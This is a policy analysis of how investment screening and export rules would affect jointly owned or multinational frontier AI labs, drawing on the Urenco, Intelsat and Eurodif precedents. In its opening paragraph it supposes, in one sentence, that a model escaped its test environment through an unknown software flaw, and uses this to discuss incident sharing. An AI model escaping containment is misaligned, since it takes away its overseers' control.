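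Secrecy can prevent cooperation that no law forbids. Labs keep their training methods from competitors, and governments classify what they know about weapons. A lab may also fear that a candid incident report will lead to lawsuits or drive away customers. Suppose an American model escaped its test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw. A useful warning to China might have to describe the flaw, and American officials might hesitate to disclose it before engineers had fixed American systems. Allies have some of the same problems, though they can usually share more.

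Governments can reduce these obstacles without relaxing their rules on ownership. They could agree in advance on a short incident report that gives the type of failure and its likely effects but leaves out the model's design. The United States could also exempt allied government testers from future export orders, so that another sudden restriction would not interrupt their work. That exemption would help Britain's AI Security Institute much more than letting a British fund buy shares in an American lab.

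## Could a jointly owned or multinational lab pass review?

A multinational lab would be an AI developer that several states, or companies from several states, own or govern together. No such lab works at the frontier today. A multinational lab's chances of passing review would depend mostly on whether the reviewing governments are also its founders, and on whether it is built from scratch or takes over part of an existing lab.

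### Who proposes one, and why

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, suggested a "CERN for AI" in 2017, named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) describes it as a pan-European organization with equal funding from its members and support from a majority of EU states. CERN's members share the cost of accelerators that small countries could not afford alone, and supporters want to share computing clusters for the same reason. But CERN's founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available, so a lab that kept its weights secret would need a different rule on publication.

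Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, went much further by proposing a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. *Taking control* (2023) adds a global cap on computing power, so that the consortium could study how to control advanced AI without racing anyone. Investment screening would then matter little, because no private frontier lab would remain for foreigners to buy into. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether states would agree to the moratorium.

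Other proposals give one country the lead. In 2025 Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, suggested Intelsat as a model. The United States founded this satellite organization with partner countries in 1964 and at first held most of the votes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers the F-35 fighter program. Allies pay into that American-led program in tiers, and higher tiers bring more technology and earlier deliveries. Belfield's partnership would include the US government, allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth, and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic.

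Belfield argues that allies in a multinational project would share a cost that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would bring chip factories, energy and researchers that the United States lacks. Having many participants would also make it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret, which might reassure China. Belfield considers several voting systems but expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or leave. He ranks a multinational project above private and purely national ones for safety and legitimacy, behind a national one for security, and last for feasibility.

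Middle powers have their own plans, which usually exclude the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposes pooling the computing power, data and researchers of countries that cannot reach the frontier alone. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. It also warns that a national champion might need so much foreign ownership that it would only partly protect sovereignty. *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, by Taylor and Tan, calls for an "Airbus for AI", a public-private lab that would train open models and give them away.

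The most detailed and most pessimistic plan from 2026 is Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026), written just after the US order that took Fable 5 offline. Under the plan, the EU, Canada and Australia would found a company, run it like a private lab and own most of it through their treasuries. Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, including $275 billion to $300 billion for some three million advanced chips and their data centers. Limits on withdrawing equity would stop members from leaving early. He doubts that any of this will happen, and offers the plan partly to show what real independence would cost.

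A smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), is going ahead. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on December 2, 2026, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The nonprofit lab will combine public computing time with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the start of work in the second quarter of 2027. By comparison, Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cluster for it $20.6 billion.

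Some analysts think middle powers should aim lower. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of the AI industry and should not cut valuable partnerships to try. The gap in hardware supports this view. Isambard-AI, Britain's public supercomputer in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

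### How the legal form changes the review

These proposals could take several legal forms, and the same partners could face very different reviews depending on which they chose.

| Legal form | What triggers review | Who could review it | Possible exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organization | Taking over an existing lab; in Canada, also setting up a new business | CFIUS for a US lab, Britain for a British one, and other host states | The founding treaty, with national laws to put it into effect |
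| Company owned by several governments | Buying a lab, or a large enough stake in one | The same authorities, plus EU member states when a non-EU government gains influence | A special statute, though ordinary clearance may be enough |
| Joint venture between labs | One partner contributes a business and a foreign partner gains control or, in some countries, influence | Each country where a partner contributes a business; the US Treasury if a partner is Chinese | Clearance, or a Treasury exemption from the outbound rules |
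| Cross-border merger | A foreign company gains control of a lab | Each country where the lab that changes hands has a business, plus competition authorities | A statute is possible but unlikely for one private deal |
| Research consortium without shared equity | Usually nothing; in Britain, a technology license | Britain, and export control authorities everywhere | Usually unnecessary |

A treaty organization would be the easiest kind of multinational lab to set up. If it hired its own researchers and bought its own computers, it would acquire no US business, so CFIUS could not review its founding. CFIUS could review its purchase of a lab in San Francisco if the organization counted as a foreign person. It probably would if foreign governments controlled it, but perhaps not if the United States held the deciding votes. The new EU regulation does not clearly cover such a body, because it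 defines a foreign company as one organized under the law of a non-EU country, and a treaty organization exists under international law.

The founding governments could write an exemption into the treaty, but its effect would depend on the jurisdiction. In the United States, a treaty overrides earlier statutes, including the one behind CFIUS, if two-thirds of the Senate consents and the treaty takes direct effect as domestic law. An agreement that the President signs alone cannot override a statute, but Congress could exempt the lab by passing an ordinary law. In Britain, a treaty changes domestic law only if Parliament legislates. EU states cannot escape an EU regulation by signing a treaty with one another, but the EU can amend the regulation or create a research body through its own legislation, as it did for supercomputers.

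An exemption might not be worth the effort, because a President who wanted the lab could let CFIUS clear it. The safe harbor would then normally protect the deal from later presidents. British ministers can likewise approve a purchase without asking Parliament.

A company owned jointly by governments would face more reviews if it grew by buying other companies. Leicht proposes spending about $25 billion on teams and technology from companies such as Mistral and Cohere. France and Canada would then review purchases by a company they partly own. France would treat Canada and Australia as foreign investors, but it could still approve their investment case by case.

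The United States would have limited power over this plan even as an outsider. If one of the acquired companies had an American office with its own staff and customers, CFIUS could review the change of control there, but the buyer could leave that office out of the deal or close it. CFIUS could do nothing about Leicht's plan to hire researchers from American labs one by one, which he calls a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage.

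EFAI avoids most investment screening. Its founding states are all in the EU, so none is a foreign investor under the EU regulation, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell. An American or Gulf company that gave it money would raise screening concerns only if it also gained influence, for example through a board seat or a computing contract. Screening would matter more if EFAI's researchers later founded companies and sold them abroad.

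Labs forming a joint venture can affect whether it is subject to US review by choosing what to contribute. US rules cover a joint venture if one partner contributes a US business and a foreign partner could gain control of that business. If an American lab licensed its weights to a new company in Toronto but kept all its staff, CFIUS would probably have no deal to review. If the lab also transferred a research team, its equipment and its contracts, it would probably be contributing a business.

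Which governments can screen a merger also depends on which company takes control. If an American lab bought Mistral, France would review the deal but CFIUS would not, because the buyer would be American. If the two combined under a French parent, CFIUS could review the transfer of the American lab. Competition authorities could examine either deal.

Labs can work together without shared ownership. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that funds safety research and runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that labs could collaborate more closely by making binding commitments directly with one another and exchanging staff expertise, neither of which requires shares. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists getting access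 to models and drawing talent away from other work as the main difficulties for an international AI safety project, and changing ownership rules would solve neither.

### A US lab and three allied governments

Suppose a Californian lab and the governments of Britain, France and Canada found a company worth $50 billion. Each government pays $10 billion for 20%. The lab receives 40% in return for contributing a copy of its best model's weights, 400 researchers in San Francisco, and its subsidiaries in London and Paris. Votes follow shares, and important decisions need a two-thirds majority.

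CFIUS would first ask whether the lab had contributed a US business. The weights alone probably would not count as one, but the weights plus 400 researchers and their equipment probably would.

If the governments had no arrangement with one another, they could argue that none of them had control. Together they have 60% of the votes, less than the two-thirds needed for an important decision, so the lab can block any such decision. To pass one, the lab needs the support of two governments. Any two governments can also block a decision, but one alone cannot.

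That argument would be hard to sustain. Governments that spend $30 billion together will want an agreement on who may use the model, how to test it and when to release it. If the agreement also commits them to vote together, CFIUS can count their stakes as a single block of 60%, enough to stop any important decision. An agreement meant to govern the lab well would therefore strengthen the case for US review.

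Without such an agreement, CFIUS would treat the three stakes differently. Britain and Canada are excepted foreign states, so CFIUS could review their stakes only if they gained control. France is not, so CFIUS could review its 20% stake if it came with a board seat and the venture were a TID US business. If the lab had kept its chatbot and all its user data out of the venture, the venture's TID status might depend on whether the weights counted as a critical technology, which in turn depends on the export rule that the government does not enforce.

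The filing rule for foreign state investors would not apply to the venture, even though foreign governments would together own 60% of a US business. Each government holds less than the required 25% of the votes. If they put their shares in a joint holding company, it would hold 60%, but each government would own only a third of the holding company, less than the required 49%. The critical technology rule might still require a filing, and even if it didn't, the partners would be unwise to invest $30 billion without the safe harbor.

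CFIUS would probably want the weights to stay on approved systems in the United States, along with the other limits it puts on foreign shareholders. The governments might refuse, because they would be paying for a model that the US government could stop them from using. US law also generally bars the Defense Department from awarding a company controlled by a foreign government any contract that requires access to the most sensitive classified information, although the department can grant a waiver.

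In Britain, the new company would acquire all of the lab's London subsidiary and so cross all three ownership thresholds at once. If the subsidiary did AI work that British law covers, the purchase would need approval, even with the British government as a shareholder. Ministers could also call in the transfer of the model weights for review if staff in London used them. They seem very unlikely to refuse a deal they had negotiated, but they could still impose conditions that bind the other owners.

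France would review the Paris subsidiary under its own law until January 2028, and under both that law and the EU regulation afterward. A venture based in London or San Francisco would count as a foreign investor. Other member states could comment, and Germany might ask whether its public services would get the same access as France's. The Commission might also have to approve the French money as state aid, and it can examine large subsidies from non-EU governments under rules that have applied since 2023.

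There is no obvious reason for any of these reviews to end in a prohibition. The result would be least certain in the United States, whose government owns none of the venture and has the most to lose from it. If the administration disliked the plan, the Commerce Department could restrict exports of the weights without waiting for a CFIUS review.

### Adding a Chinese partner

Now suppose a Beijing lab joins as a fourth founding partner. It contributes 50 researchers and takes 5% out of the American lab's share.

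The US outbound investment rules would block a joint venture between the American lab and the Beijing lab before CFIUS had to decide anything. They ban joint ventures with Chinese partners to develop frontier models, however small the Chinese stake. If the Beijing lab joined a few years later, lawyers might dispute whether the American lab was entering a new venture, but any new American investment would raise the same problem.

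If the Beijing lab gave up its votes, board rights and technical access, its 5% stake would be passive and fall outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. The outbound ban would still apply, because the American lab would be founding a venture with a Chinese partner. If the 50 researchers did join, their access would allow CFIUS to review the stake, and their work with American technology might also need export licenses. Britain and France could also examine what the Chinese partner would learn, even though 5% is far below their usual thresholds.

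The venture would probably also need China's permission, because Chinese officials can review transfers of technical experts abroad and might claim a say over the resulting product, as they did with Manus. So even a US administration that wanted the venture could not approve it alone.

The US government could remove its own obstacles to a jointly owned lab through a Treasury exemption or a new statute. Belfield thinks it should not, because a project shared with China would carry a very high risk of espionage and model theft. He instead suggests giving China redacted results from the project's risk assessments and tests. This would not require joint ownership, and it might reassure China without giving away an advantage.

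### Lessons from uranium and satellites

Governments have shared ownership of sensitive technology before. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that proposals for new AI institutions often borrow from the nuclear field, although some scholars expect AI governance to be spread across several overlapping bodies.

Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations, is the closest precedent for a jointly owned lab. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set it up under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The British and Dutch states now own a third each, and two German energy companies own the rest. A committee of the three governments must agree unanimously on security and on transfers of the technology, so the owners cannot decide these matters on commercial grounds alone. A 1992 agreement with the United States prepared the way for a Urenco plant in New Mexico, which opened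 in 2010. Foreign states can co-own a sensitive facility on American soil if a treaty specifies who may have access to which information.

Under a 2005 treaty, a French state-controlled company bought half of the manufacturer of Urenco's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The French company's enrichment plant receives the centrifuges sealed, and its operators do not get the designs. A multinational lab could copy this arrangement by letting members use a model through an interface while a small team held the weights.

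The worst leak in Urenco's history came through a subcontractor, not its shareholders. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1975 and used them in its nuclear weapons program. Pakistan still needed years of work and a worldwide purchasing network to turn the designs into a working plant. AI is different because someone who stole a model's weights could run it as soon as they had enough chips. Belfield notes that fewer companies control key steps in making AI chips than make sensitive nuclear equipment. Governments may therefore be able to deny a thief the hardware for a large training run, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips.

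Owning part of a multinational project doesn't guarantee access to what it produces. Iran never received any enriched uranium from Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company in which it held an indirect stake. In 1975 Iran acquired 40% of a French holding company that owned 25% of Eurodif, giving it 10% indirectly. It also lent $1 billion for the plant and expected a tenth of the enriched uranium. After the 1979 revolution, Iran stopped its payments and canceled its nuclear contracts. It later demanded uranium again, but France refused. The dispute ended in 1991 with a settlement that returned Iran's money, and Iran kept its shares.

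Eurodif is an encouraging precedent for a government worried about hostile investors, because France kept both the technology and the enriched uranium from Iran, a shareholder it no longer trusted. The other members of a multinational lab would see it differently. Iran has since cited Eurodif as a reason not to depend on foreign enrichment, and allies who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 might reason the same way about an American host. Each member could protect itself by keeping its own copy of the weights, but every copy gives spies another target and, unlike a delivery of uranium, can be used indefinitely. It will therefore be very hard to give members assured access while keeping the weights tightly guarded.

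Intelsat faced a different problem: how to give a dominant country enough votes that it would take part, without leaving the others powerless. Comsat, the American member, began with about 61% of the shares. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and capped any member's votes at 40%. An important decision needed the support of either at least four board members who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the board members, regardless of their shares. The United States could therefore usually block a decision, but not one that nearly all the other board members supported.

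This formula would appeal to allies who want a real say in a lab. Washington would be harder to persuade, because losing a vote on releasing a model that could break into military networks is more serious than losing one on satellite prices. Weighted votes also work best when members can measure what each contributes and uses. Intelsat's members could count telephone circuits, but a lab's members would have to compare money, chips, electricity and researchers, and they might disagree about how to value each. Intelsat also didn't bring rivals together at the start, and the Soviet Union founded a competing organization, Intersputnik, in 1971.

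### Would governments simply legislate around screening?

One view is that screening could never stop a lab that governments wanted, because the officials reviewing the deal would work for the governments that founded the lab. Parliaments would have to approve enormous sums for a project on Leicht's scale, and could easily add a clause on investment review. Governments have made law for particular companies before. Congress passed a law in 1962 to create Comsat, and Urenco's founders wrote a treaty to suit the company they wanted.

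The opposite view is that legislation is slow and political support can disappear. CERN's convention took about 15 months to come into force after the first signatures, and Intelsat's permanent agreements took about 18 months, although both projects had already started under temporary arrangements. A frontier lab could train several generations of models in that time. Without a treaty or a statute, a project might depend on a single administration, and the US Steel case showed how quickly a new President can reverse a decision.

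Screening is probably less of an obstacle when every government with power over the lab is also a founder than when a company takes the lead. Seven states launched EFAI, for example, without a foreign investor to review. An American lab that wanted to become multinational for safety reasons could not change the CFIUS statute, and the prospect of a long review might drive away its partners before any official objected.

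A government outside the project can also do much more damage with tools other than screening. Leicht worries mainly that Washington would refuse to sell chips to the lab, and he suggests threatening to withhold European chip-making machines in return. Screening would matter most after the founding, when members wanted to add a partner or change their rights. CFIUS's clearance of the original deal would not cover a new foreign investor. Founders who expected politics to turn against them would do well to settle each member's votes, access and exit terms in the first agreement.
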